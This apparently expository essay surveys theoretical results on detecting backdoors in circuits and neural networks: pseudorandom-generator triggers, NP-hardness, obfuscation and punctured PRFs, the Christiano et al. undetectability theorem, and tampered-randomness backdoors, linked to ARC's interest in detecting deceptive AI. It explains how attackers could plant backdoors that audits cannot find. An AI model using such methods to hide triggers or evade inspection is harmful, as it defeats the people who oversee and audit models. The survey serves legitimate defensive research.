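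### A hidden trigger in a readable circuit

Reading a circuit's description can also be enough to expose a backdoor. If the attacker builds the rule "flip the output when x equals t" into a circuit in the obvious way, anyone can read all 128 bits of t from the gates. So the attacker needs a circuit that recognises the trigger without containing it.

A pseudorandom generator makes this possible. Let G stretch 128 bits into 256. The attacker picks a random seed s, which will be the trigger, computes y = G(s), and puts only y into the circuit. The backdoored function is

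g_y(x) = f(x) if G(x) ≠ y, and 1 − f(x) if G(x) = y.

Its circuit consists of the circuits for f and G, plus a few hundred gates to compare G(x) with y and flip the output.

If y is instead 256 random bits in the same circuit, it is an output of G with probability at most 2^-128. The comparison then almost certainly never succeeds, so the circuit computes f on every input and has no backdoor, though some of its gates are useless.

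Suppose an efficient detector passes 95% of the circuits with a random y and only 10% of those with y = G(s). Then anybody can use it to attack G. Given a 256-bit string y, they build the circuit for g_y and run the detector on it. If the circuit passes, they guess that y is random, and otherwise they guess that it came from G. This distinguishes G's outputs from random strings with advantage 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so no such detector exists if G is secure.

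A much worse detector would also break G. If it passed 60% of the harmless circuits and 59% of the backdoored ones, its advantage would be 0.01, far more than a secure generator allows. One-way functions are enough to build G, so a detector that worked on all circuits would mean that neither one-way functions nor pseudorandom functions exist. The assumption behind Razborov and Rudich's theorem would then be false.

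The defender may know everything about the design except s. Whoever attacks G in this way chooses f and builds the circuit, so they can also give the detector f and the location of y. Knowing the original function doesn't help a fast detector here, though it would let a slow exhaustive search succeed.

The backdoor is also as rare as the definition requires. Any other seed that produces the same y is also a trigger. But if a noticeable fraction of all seeds produced the same output as a random seed, G would be insecure, because somebody could test whether y came from G by trying a few seeds at random.

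Cryptographers have long used the argument's main step, which is to replace an output of G with a random string. *Witness Encryption and its Applications* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2022) uses this step to analyse a scheme that encrypts a message so that anyone who can solve a given puzzle can read it. In one application, the secret key is s, the public key is t = G(s), and the puzzle is to show that t is an output of G. The security proof replaces t with a random string. No efficient attacker can notice the change, but the puzzle now almost certainly has no solution, so the message is safe. In the detector argument, a backdoor with no trigger takes the place of the unsolvable puzzle.

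It doesn't matter whether the detector uses statistics or a detailed understanding of the circuit, as long as it is efficient. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes the same point about interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. If no efficient algorithm can recognise a kind of behaviour, understanding the model won't let anyone recognise it either.

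However, the argument does not apply when the defender can examine the trigger. When the dishonest loan applicant submits s, the bank can run the circuit and see that the gate comparing G(s) with y outputs 1. This check is easy even though it is hard to decide in advance whether the comparison could ever succeed. Christiano and colleagues therefore needed obfuscation, in addition to a form of pseudorandom function, for their theorem about run-time detection.

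### Flagging every comparison

A defender could flag any circuit that compares the output of a pseudorandom generator with a fixed string. This rule catches every backdoor of the form g_y. It doesn't break G, because it also flags every circuit with a random y and so has advantage 0 at distinguishing outputs of G from random strings. However, it raises a false alarm on every harmless circuit that contains such a comparison.

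How much these false positives matter depends on the clean population. Suppose a share p of the clean networks that a defender has to judge are harmless circuits of the form g_y, with a random y. If an efficient detector flags 90% of the circuits with y = G(s), it must flag almost exactly 90% of those with a random y, since otherwise it would break G. Its false positive rate over the whole clean population is then at least about 0.9p. If p is one in a thousand, this bound is 0.09%, and few people would notice a rate that low. If p is a half, the bound is 45%, and the detector is useless. If p is zero, the argument doesn't limit the detector.

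So the barrier applies only to detectors that must accept a broad population of clean networks. A detector for all circuits has to accept those containing a comparison that never succeeds, because they compute the function f correctly. Someone scanning image classifiers from a known training procedure may never encounter such a circuit, and could reasonably reject a network that contains an unexplained 256-bit comparison.

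The rule would be a nuisance for ordinary software. A traditional Unix system stores the result of applying a hard-to-invert function to a user's password, rather than the password itself. When the user logs in, the system applies the same function to what they type and compares the results. *On obfuscating point functions* (2022) treats this as a way to hide a point function, which returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Somebody who sees the stored value can do little better than guess likely passwords. Much like g_y with y = G(s), a login program behaves differently on one secret input that nobody can easily read from the code. It is harmless because the system's owner wants it to do this, which no examination of the function could reveal.

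Additional information can also distinguish cases that look the same in the finished circuit. A defender who watches somebody generate y may easily be able to tell whether it came from a seed. ARC suggests a similar approach to detecting deceptive AI systems, since developers can observe the whole training process as well as the resulting model.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) used statistics instead of cryptography to prove that universal detection, which assumes nothing about the adversary, is impossible unless the data can take only very few values. They concluded that a working detector must rely, explicitly or implicitly, on some knowledge of the adversary. The rule about comparisons does so by assuming that attackers will use a particular design. Their theorem doesn't rule out detectors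 that succeed in specific settings, and they point out that such detectors exist.

The rule also assumes that a defender can recognise the comparison. An attacker might disguise it by obfuscating the circuit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concerns backdoors that even a detector with unlimited time couldn't find from the weights.

### Worst-case hardness

A separate group of results concerns detectors that must be right about every network, however unlikely it is. Most of these results involve NP-hard problems. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, which would mean that P = NP.

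One such problem is Circuit-SAT, which asks whether any input makes a given circuit C return 1. To connect it with backdoors, let f be the original function and let g be the exclusive-or of f and C. g differs from f on exactly the inputs that make C return 1. Each such input is a potential trigger, and if there are none, g is identical to f. An efficient algorithm that always decided correctly whether g is identical to f would therefore solve Circuit-SAT.

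Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that an imperfect test also works, provided its result depends only on the function that the circuit computes. They use a standard technique that, with reasonable probability, turns C into a circuit that returns 1 on exactly one input (if C ever returned 1). They then shift that input to a random position and combine the circuit with f as before. If C can return 1, even a test that reacts to changes in f at only 1% of positions would eventually react after enough attempts. If C can't, f stays the same, so the test never reacts.

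The problem is hard even for very simple networks. Agarwal cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The blog post *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* gives a short proof for networks with one hidden layer. The task is to decide whether any input can raise the output to a given level that represents bad behaviour. The proof starts with a logical formula made of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is true, or x3 is false". Deciding whether all the clauses can be true at once is the NP-complete problem 3SAT.

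The network has an input x for each variable, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Four neurons per variable compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x − 1).

This is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, and falls again beyond them. With n variables, these terms add up to n only if every input is exactly +1 or −1. Each clause adds one more neuron, which subtracts 1 if all three of the clause's conditions fail and subtracts nothing otherwise. The output can therefore reach n if and only if some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. The post's example, with four variables and four clauses, needs only 20 hidden neurons.

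Another problem of this kind, closer to natural properties, is to decide whether a function has a smaller circuit when we are given a circuit for it instead of its truth table. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that an efficient randomised algorithm for this would yield one for Circuit-SAT. Given a circuit C, they choose a random function h on a few additional bits and build "C(x) AND h(y)". If C never returns 1, the combined circuit always returns 0, and a tiny circuit can replace it. If C returns 1 for some x, the combined circuit computes h on that x, and h almost certainly needs a large circuit. Here C works like a trigger condition and h like the complicated behaviour it triggers, so even deciding whether a circuit hides anything complicated is hard in the worst case.

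In a paper on obfuscation, Boaz Barak and colleagues conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of functions by reading their circuits, then an efficient algorithm can also decide it using only queries and the circuit's size. Impagliazzo and colleagues call this the Black-Box Hypothesis. If it is true, the query bound above also applies to detectors that read the circuit, as long as their verdicts depend only on the function. Proving the hypothesis looks difficult because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Disproving it looks difficult too, since Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that a strong enough counterexample would give a surprisingly fast way to solve Circuit-SAT.

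The hypothesis has been proved for very weak detectors, those that are themselves AC0 circuits. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, showed without any unproved assumption that if such a detector's verdict on a general circuit depends only on the function the circuit computes, then the detector gives every circuit the same verdict.

Their proof uses the fact that AC0 circuits can't compute parity. Suppose an AC0 detector passes some circuit A and flags some circuit B. For any string y, there is a circuit D_y that has y written into it, computes the parity of y, and then behaves like A if the parity is 0 and like B if it is 1. The detector must pass D_y in the first case and flag it in the second, so its output gives the parity of y. Only the bits of y vary from one D_y description to the next, so the detector would provide an AC0 circuit for parity, which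 doesn't exist. The same method works for some other weak classes, including depth-two circuits of majority gates. It doesn't apply to polynomial-time detectors, because they can compute parity.

Agarwal also considers networks that can simulate any computer program. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm, however slow, can decide any non-trivial property of what such programs compute. But, as Agarwal acknowledges, language models in use have a limited context window and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

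All these results are less discouraging for a practical defender than the argument about G. If P ≠ NP, any efficient detector meant to work on all networks makes mistakes on some of them, but those networks might be so contrived that nobody ever encounters one. Reluplex and Marabou already give exact answers about ReLU networks, and although they take exponential time in the worst case, the worst case need not be typical. The argument about G is stronger because it gives an attacker a way to generate hard cases at random, drawing circuits on which no efficient detector can do noticeably better than chance.

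*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* separates these situations by where the networks come from. In worst-case detection, the defender may face any network. In inserted-backdoor detection, an adversary adds backdoors to networks from a known distribution, and the defender must tell the altered networks from the originals. The argument about G concerns inserted-backdoor detection. In average-case detection, nobody inserts a backdoor, and the defender must tell which ordinary networks happen to have one. The post conjectures that this is the easiest of the three. It also objects that inserted-backdoor detection ignores whether the original networks were already full of inputs that trigger bad behaviour, as modern ones are.

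NP-hardness alone is of little use to an attacker. To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs both a formula that the defender can't solve and its solution, because the solution is the trigger. One-way functions make it possible to produce hard problems together with their solutions. In the argument about G, the attacker does this by choosing s first and then computing y.

Suppose that f is public and that attackers use a known, efficient procedure to turn random bits into a backdoored network and a trigger for it. If one-way functions didn't exist, a defender could efficiently find random bits that produce the same network in most cases (at least for infinitely many input sizes). Running the procedure on those bits would give the defender a working trigger, though perhaps not the one the attacker had in mind. The defender would never flag a clean network, because they could check whether the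 network's output on the supposed trigger differs from f's. This would work even if P ≠ NP. But the defender would have to know the attackers' procedure, and Pichler and colleagues found that a detector can't do without this sort of knowledge.

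## Can a detector escape by reading the weights?

A pseudorandom function is secure only while its key stays hidden, and a neural network that computes one has to contain the key somewhere in its weights. A white-box detector can read those weights, so pseudorandomness might not protect a backdoor against it.

The backdoor g_y partly meets this objection, because its circuit contains y = G(s) but not the trigger s. But anyone who reads the circuit can still see that it compares something with y, and can watch the comparison succeed if they also have the trigger.

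Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand, and it can hide both clues. Christiano and colleagues used one kind, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), to prove their theorem about run-time detection. So reading the weights won't always reveal a backdoor, even to a defender who has the trigger.

### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

An ideal obfuscator would turn a program into a "virtual black box", meaning that anything people could efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also compute just by running it on inputs of their choice. White-box access would then give a detector no advantage over black-box access, and the detector would again have to search for one trigger among 2^128 inputs.

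Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than queries to it would. The proof uses two programs that share two long random strings, α and β. Program C returns β on the input α and 0 on every other input. Program D takes another program, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the answer is β. Somebody who can only query C and D has almost no chance of hitting on α, so C looks to them as if it always returns 0. But somebody who has the code of C, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get a 1.

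Barak and colleagues also built pseudorandom functions that are secure by the usual definition, yet anyone who has a program that computes one of them can efficiently recover its key. The objection is correct for these functions, and no rewriting of the weights could hide the key. Under widely believed assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, programs that can't be turned into virtual black boxes exist even in TC0, the class that resembles shallow neural networks. However, these examples are contrived, and an attacker can choose a different function.

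Barak and colleagues therefore proposed weaker definitions, of which cryptographers have used iO the most. iO requires the obfuscated circuit to compute the same function as the original. It also requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other with more than negligible advantage. For example, "(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)" and "(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))" both compute the majority of three bits, the first with five gates and the second with four. If we add a useless gate to the second to match their sizes and then obfuscate either one, nobody can efficiently work out which we started from. The lecture slides *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2013) emphasise that this holds even for somebody who knows both originals.

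According to the same slides, iO is easy if speed doesn't matter. The obfuscator can list all circuits in alphabetical order and output the first that computes the same function as its input. Both majority circuits then become the same circuit, so they can't be distinguished. Doing something similar in polynomial time is the hard part. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) shows how to do it if four assumptions hold, all about problems that researchers had studied for other reasons.

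iO doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every program for a function gives away its key, an iO-obfuscated program does too. What it does guarantee is that no other method of about the same output size hides more. Suppose some cleverer method turns C into a well-hidden circuit C′. If we pad C to the size of C′ and apply iO to both, the results are indistinguishable. Since anyone holding C′ could have applied iO to it themselves, the obfuscated C gives away no more than C′ does.

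A more serious limitation for an attacker is that iO's guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input. A backdoored circuit disagrees with the original on at least one input, so iO alone doesn't hide a backdoor.

### The game between attacker and defender

Christiano and colleagues define defence as a game about a class F of functions from n bits to one bit. It goes as follows.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f in F.
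2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker looks at x* and chooses a backdoored function f* in F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input x from D. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*. The defender must say which of these happened.

In the bank example, the defender is given one classifier and one loan application, and must decide whether the application is ordinary or the one that triggers a backdoor. The defender can read the classifier's full description and draw more random applications from D, but never gets both f and f* to compare. If f* breaks the rules in step 3 and the coin lands tails, the defender wins regardless of the answer given.

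A defender who tosses a coin wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers with unlimited computing power. F is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ achieves this. The definition limits ε because, except in trivial cases, an attacker who may alter too many inputs can beat even a defender with unlimited time.

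The order of the steps matters. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with indicator functions, each of which returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Let D be uniform, and suppose the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger. If the trigger is 101, the attacker takes f to be the indicator of 101 and f* to be the indicator of a random point, say 011. (If the random point is also 101, the attacker moves f's point instead.) The two functions differ on only two inputs, including the trigger, so f* is allowed as long as ε is at least 2/2^n.

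The defender now gets the indicator of a random point and an unrelated random input whether the coin lands heads or tails. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no defender can win more than half the time. The attacker has cheated, in a sense, by starting with a function that already had a special case at the trigger and then removing it.

With the steps in the proper order, the same class is easy to defend. The attacker has to commit to f, the indicator of some point a, before the referee draws x*. The trigger is almost certainly some other input, on which f returns 0. So f* must return 1 there, which makes it the indicator of x*. The defender can flag any input on which the function returns 1. This fails only if the random input or the trigger happens to be a, so the defender loses with probability 2^-n.

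### Puncturing a pseudorandom function

Christiano and colleagues hide a backdoor from this defender by combining iO with a puncturable PRF, which is a PRF with an extra procedure that turns a key K and an input x* into a punctured key, Punc(K, x*). The punctured key gives the correct value on every input except x*. The value at x* looks random, even to somebody who holds the punctured key and knows x*.

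*Constraining Pseudorandom Functions Privately*, by Boneh, Lewi and Wu, explains that the tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali already has this feature. Suppose the inputs have three bits and the key is punctured at 101. The path from the root to that leaf passes through nodes 1 and 10. The punctured key consists of the strings at the neighbours of this path, nodes 0, 11 and 100. Anyone can compute the leaves 000, 001, 010 and 011 from the string at 0, and the leaves 110 and 111 from the string at 11. Node 100 is itself a leaf, so only 101 is missing. For 128-bit inputs, a punctured key contains 128 strings, which are enough to compute the function at 2^128 − 1 inputs.

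Another hybrid argument shows that the missing value looks random. The strings at nodes 0 and 1 are the two halves of G(K). The punctured key doesn't include K, so no efficient test can distinguish these halves from two independent random strings. The string at node 1 can therefore be treated as a fresh random seed. The punctured key doesn't include that string either, so the strings at 10 and 11 also look random and independent. The same reasoning applies to the strings at 100 and 101, so knowing the one at 100 doesn't help in guessing the one at 101.

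The construction needs only a pseudorandom generator, so it can be built from one-way functions. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (2026) uses a more general definition, in which the key can be punctured at any polynomial number of points and the adversary may have a quantum computer.

Boneh and colleagues point out that this kind of punctured key reveals which point is missing. In the example, anyone who sees strings for the nodes 0, 11 and 100 can work out that the missing point is 101. An attacker who put the punctured key in a network's weights without disguising it would reveal the trigger to anyone who could read them.

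### Why polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable

Christiano and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.5 that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. Their proof describes one attacker that no efficient defender can beat.

Let C_K be a circuit for a puncturable PRF with key K and one output bit. The attacker takes D to be uniform, picks K at random, and lets f be an obfuscation of C_K. Then the referee draws x*. Consider the program

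P_b(x) = C_Punc(K, x*)(x) if x ≠ x*, and b if x = x*.

It contains the punctured key, the point x* and the bit b, but not K. If b is the correct value C_K(x*), the program computes the same function as C_K. Let f̃ be an obfuscation of this correct version. If b is the opposite bit, 1 − C_K(x*), the program differs from C_K at x* and nowhere else. The attacker obfuscates this version to get f*. It is a valid backdoor with ε = 2^-n, the smallest possible share of inputs. (The attacker first pads all the circuits to the same size.)

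The defender has to tell (f, x) from (f*, x*). Christiano and colleagues connect these by a chain in which ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart:

(f, x) ≈ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*).

The attacker fixes f before the referee draws the trigger, so x and x* are both uniformly random inputs independent of f. Replacing x with x* therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. This step needs no cryptography, but it would fail if the attacker could choose the trigger.

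The step that replaces f with f̃ uses iO. C_K and the correct version of the program have the same size and give the same output on every input, so no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscations. Knowing x* doesn't help the defender, since iO is secure even against someone who knows both original circuits.

This step also answers the objection about keys. The attacker built f from K, but f is computationally indistinguishable from f̃, which can be built from the punctured key and one extra bit. A detector that could efficiently extract K from f could therefore also extract it from f̃. Anyone with the punctured key could then guess the extra bit, build f̃, recover K half the time, and compute the value at x*, which puncturing is supposed to prevent.

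Replacing f̃ with f* changes the function's value at x*, so iO's guarantee does not apply to this step. The proof uses puncturing instead. Suppose a detector passes f̃ with probability p and f* with probability q. A codebreaker attacking the PRF receives the punctured key, the point x*, and a bit b that is either the correct value C_K(x*) or a coin toss. The codebreaker builds P_b, obfuscates it, and gives the detector the result and x*. If b is the correct value, the detector passes the circuit with probability p. If b is a coin toss, it is correct half the time, so the detector passes the circuit with probability (p + q)/2. The codebreaker therefore has advantage (p − q)/2, which must be negligible if the PRF is secure. The obfuscator must run in polynomial time, because otherwise the codebreaker's attack would be too slow to contradict the PRF's security.

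Suppose a detector passes 95% of the clean pairs (f, x) and only 10% of the backdoored pairs (f*, x*). It must also pass 95% of the pairs (f, x*), because these have the same distribution as (f, x). If it passes 60% of the pairs (f̃, x*), it breaks iO with advantage 0.35 and the PRF with advantage 0.25. A different pass rate for (f̃, x*) would change these two advantages, but the pass rate must still fall by a total of 0.85 between (f, x*) and (f*, x*).

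An efficient defender's pass rate can therefore fall by only a negligible amount, so the defender wins the game with probability at most one half plus half of that amount. If the class were efficiently defendable, then for any fixed confidence, such as 99%, an efficient defender would win with that probability whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial. This requirement applies at ε = 2^-n once n is large, because 2^-n eventually falls below every inverse polynomial.

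The attacker must keep K and the obfuscator's random bits secret, but can publish everything else about the method. A defender who had K could compute C_K on the input and compare the result with the network's output, which is one reason records of how a model was made might help.

The defender would also win with a copy of f, because a defender who has the trigger only needs to know what f would have returned on the trigger. The proof prevents the defender from knowing this by choosing an f whose values look random. In the argument about g_y, by contrast, the defender could know f and still not find out whether the network had a trigger.

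A bank is therefore unlikely to buy f. With a real loan classifier, the bank might be able to predict the right decision on one application from the decisions on others, and a flipped decision would then stand out. Christiano and colleagues proved that defence is possible for all efficiently learnable classes of functions. A useful classifier could still contain a pseudorandom part, for instance if it used pseudorandom bits to settle the closest 1% of cases. But the same trick would then protect only triggers among those cases, and a random trigger would have only a 1% chance of being one of them. So Theorem 5.5 refutes any claim to defend all polynomial-size circuits, but it doesn't show that a given useful classifier is hard to defend.

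### Why the theorem needs two assumptions

iO alone would not be enough for the proof. If P = NP, finding the alphabetically first equivalent circuit is easy, so iO exists, but one-way functions do not. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, showed that only a little more is necessary. If efficient iO exists, and some problem in NP is hard in the worst case for efficient randomised algorithms at all large enough input sizes, then one-way functions exist.

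Their simplest argument assumes that the obfuscator never changes a circuit's behaviour. Let Z be a circuit that always returns 0, and let iO(Z; r) be the result of obfuscating Z using random bits r. Anyone who could invert the function that takes r to iO(Z; r) could test whether a formula of the same size as Z is satisfiable. They would obfuscate the formula and use the inverter to look for an r that makes iO(Z; r) equal to the result. If the formula is unsatisfiable, it behaves exactly like Z, so its obfuscations look like those of Z and the inverter succeeds about as often as usual. If the formula is satisfiable, it behaves differently from Z, so no such r exists. Measuring the inverter's success rate would therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

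If an efficient defender exists for all polynomial-size circuits, then either efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is impossible, or every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm that works for infinitely many input sizes.

ARC suggests that the assumption about obfuscation might be weakened to the existence of a private puncturable PRF. Boneh and colleagues introduced this notion for keys that don't reveal where they have been punctured. Someone who picks two inputs and receives a key punctured at one of them must be unable to tell which. At the punctured point, the key returns an unpredictable value, because an error or a fixed value would reveal the point. Boneh and colleagues' first constructions used either iO or multilinear maps, another cryptographic tool. Attacks had already invalidated many of the basic assumptions about multilinear maps.

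### How the proof compares with Razborov and Rudich's

Both proofs turn a successful test into an attack on a pseudorandom function, and both can use the Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree. Razborov and Rudich replace the whole pseudorandom function with a random one, which almost certainly has no small circuit. Christiano and colleagues replace only one output bit, so the functions at both ends of the chain have small circuits, as clean and backdoored networks do.

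Razborov and Rudich didn't need an obfuscator because a natural property reads only a truth table, and writing out a truth table is a form of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), though an exponentially slow one. The table reveals nothing about the key beyond what the function's values reveal. A network's weights can reveal more, so an efficient obfuscator is needed to hide the rest.

Christiano and colleagues don't need the extra-hard generators that Razborov and Rudich had to assume, but they do need iO. Assuming iO lets them reach the stronger conclusion that the backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who has the trigger and can run the circuit on it, gate by gate.

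Obfuscation would also strengthen Razborov and Rudich's own barrier. The minimum circuit size problem asks whether a function, given by its truth table, has a circuit of at most a given size. An efficient algorithm for this problem would give a natural property useful against P/poly, since it could accept exactly the functions that need large circuits. Nobody knows whether the problem is NP-complete, but Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Volkovich (2018) proved in *The Power of Natural Properties as Oracles* that, if iO exists, an efficient randomised algorithm that never errs can solve the problem only if such algorithms exist for everything in NP. The proof again obfuscates a circuit Z that always returns 0. An algorithm for minimum circuit size could invert functions such as iO(Z; r) often enough to decide satisfiability.

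A defender could flag every circuit that looks obfuscated, but, like the rule against comparisons, this would raise false alarms on harmless circuits, including f. This policy is reasonable for a bank that has no use for obfuscated models, but less so for a firm whose suppliers obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets.

### Would a trained network be obfuscated?

Theorem 5.5 concerns Boolean circuits. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectability based on obfuscation to neural networks, again assuming one-way functions and iO.

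One objection is that ordinary training is unlikely to produce something as precise as a punctured key inside a cryptographic obfuscator. Training adjusts weights a little at a time to reduce errors on examples, and there is no obvious reason why this should create such a structure. Christiano and colleagues agree that it is unlikely. The objection matters most for their comparison between backdoors and deceptive AI systems.

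ARC replies that it is "much more plausible" that a trained network would be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, meaning that it treats certain inputs as exceptions and that nobody can see from the weights how it does so. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer trained networks already find most of them largely unintelligible.

This makes the danger harder to dismiss, but the theorem doesn't cover it. iO defeats every efficient test, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a better method might make sense of a network that people can't understand now. Informal obfuscation can also be partial. A detector that caught 70% of the exceptions learned in training would not break any cryptographic assumption.

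ARC therefore proposes making the game more like training. One version would require the original function to come from learning on a dataset. Others would limit the attacker's computing power, or let the attacker choose the trigger as long as it satisfies some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

The objection is weaker when somebody plants the backdoor on purpose, because the dishonest firm can produce the weights with any program it likes instead of training the network. The bank's best response may be to check whether the weights look like they came from training, since those of an obfuscated circuit converted into a network probably would not.

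## What if the weights look like those of an honestly trained network?

A dishonest firm may be able to hide a backdoor without obfuscation. Many training procedures begin by drawing random numbers. The firm can choose those numbers itself, then follow the rest of the procedure exactly, on the right data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some simple networks, no efficient detector can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026) describes a class of deep networks for which even a detector with unlimited time can do little better than guess.

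Checking whether the weights look trained would not help the bank against these backdoors, but it might help against obfuscated ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem about obfuscated networks applies only if the honest networks also contain obfuscated circuits.

### Hidden evidence and missing evidence

Honest training and backdooring both involve randomness, so each defines a probability distribution over networks. The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage at telling them apart.

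Total variation distance measures how far apart the distributions are when tests can take as long as they like. If the honest procedure produces the weights w with probability P(w) and the backdooring one produces them with probability Q(w), the distance is

½ · Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|,

where the sum runs over all possible w. (For continuous weights, an integral replaces the sum.) The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It also equals the largest advantage that any test can have, which belongs to the test that answers "backdoored" whenever Q(w) is greater than P(w). If the distance is 0.01 and half the networks have backdoors, no detector can be right more than 50.5% of the time.

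Two distributions can be very far apart and still computationally indistinguishable. For a pseudorandom generator that turns 128 bits into 256, the total variation distance between its outputs and random strings is at least 1 − 2^-128. A backdoor hidden this way leaves evidence in the weights, but the defender doesn't have time to find it. The weights contain hardly any evidence if the total variation distance between backdoored and honestly trained weights is small.

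### The 2022 theorems

Assuming only that one-way functions exist, Goldwasser and colleagues prove in their first theorem that every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient black-box detector can distinguish from the original. The backdoor checks for a digital signature. An auditor reading the network might notice it but couldn't trigger it, and seeing other people's triggered inputs wouldn't help the auditor make new ones.

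The white-box theorems concern random-feature models. The first layer of such a model has random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer, which combines the first layer's outputs into an answer. In a popular version called random Fourier features, each first-layer unit applies a cosine to a randomly weighted sum of the inputs.

For these models, an attacker can make a small change to almost any input flip the answer. For an input of d numbers, the change affects about d^ε of them, where ε can be any positive constant. With a million numbers and ε = 1/3, that is about 100. The attacker tampers only with the source of the random weights and leaves the data and training algorithm unchanged. No efficient detector can distinguish the resulting network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data.

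This theorem relies on the difficulty of lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. One lattice problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient quantum algorithm solves this problem, or a related one, for every lattice. A detector that did noticeably better than chance on typical backdoored networks would yield an algorithm that worked even on the hardest lattices. An attacker needs detection to be hard in typical cases, and the theorem shows that it is if the lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

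A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. It assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. This is the problem of distinguishing a random graph from one in which all the nodes in a hidden group have been connected to each other.

Both white-box theorems work like Razborov and Rudich's, since a successful detector would distinguish something pseudorandom from something random. Here the pseudorandom object is a collection of weights instead of a function. The theorems also limit what anyone can certify. Even if someone found a way to train random-feature models that had no adversarial examples, an attacker could produce a model that no efficient test could distinguish from them, although almost every input to it had an adversarial example.

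How much the attacker gains is less clear. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key allows much smaller changes to an input than ordinary adversarial examples need. But they didn't prove that people without the key can't do as well, and according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, people without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find even smaller changes. The key is also hard to keep secret, because anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns how to trigger the backdoor on every other input.

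In most networks, gradient descent adjusts all the weights rather than leaving the first layer random. If an attacker tampered only with the starting weights and then trained the whole network honestly, the result would still be indistinguishable from an honest network. Otherwise, an efficient detector could tell the tampered starting weights from honest ones by running the training and checking the result. But nobody has proved that the backdoor would still work after training.

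### A backdoor that leaves almost no evidence

The 2026 theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses n inputs into a much smaller number m of values, using random weights drawn from a bell curve, which training never changes. Such compression roughly preserves the distances between data points.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
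- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel intensities from 0 to 255.

Vafa (2026), a coauthor of the theorem, adds in the MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML* that there is no hard limit on depth. But the second condition excludes most classifiers, since reducing an image to one of ten categories discards most of the differences between images. Vafa and coauthors therefore tested their backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar clothes.

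The backdoor lets the attacker find collisions rather than flip labels. A collision is a pair of different inputs that give almost the same output, and the attacker can find one for any input. In a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images match, the attacker could use collisions to produce false matches.

The theorem states that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. For n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.01.

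The distance is small because honest networks have collisions too. A random first layer typically has a great many, although nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The attacker's first layer differs only in that the attacker knows one of its collisions. The backdooring procedure scales each first layer's honest probability in proportion to its number of collisions. Suppose that half of all first layers had 99 collisions and the other half had 101. The attacker would then produce the first kind with probability 0.495 and the second with 0.505, so the distance from honest training would be 0.005. The proof shows that in the real case, too, the number of collisions varies little between first layers.

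The later layers can't help anyone detect the attacker, because the same procedure trains them in both cases, and applying the same procedure to two distributions never moves them further apart.

A detector with unlimited computing power could list every collision in a network but could not determine whether anyone had planted one of them. In this case, whether the network has a backdoor depends on what its maker knows, and the weights contain almost no information about that.

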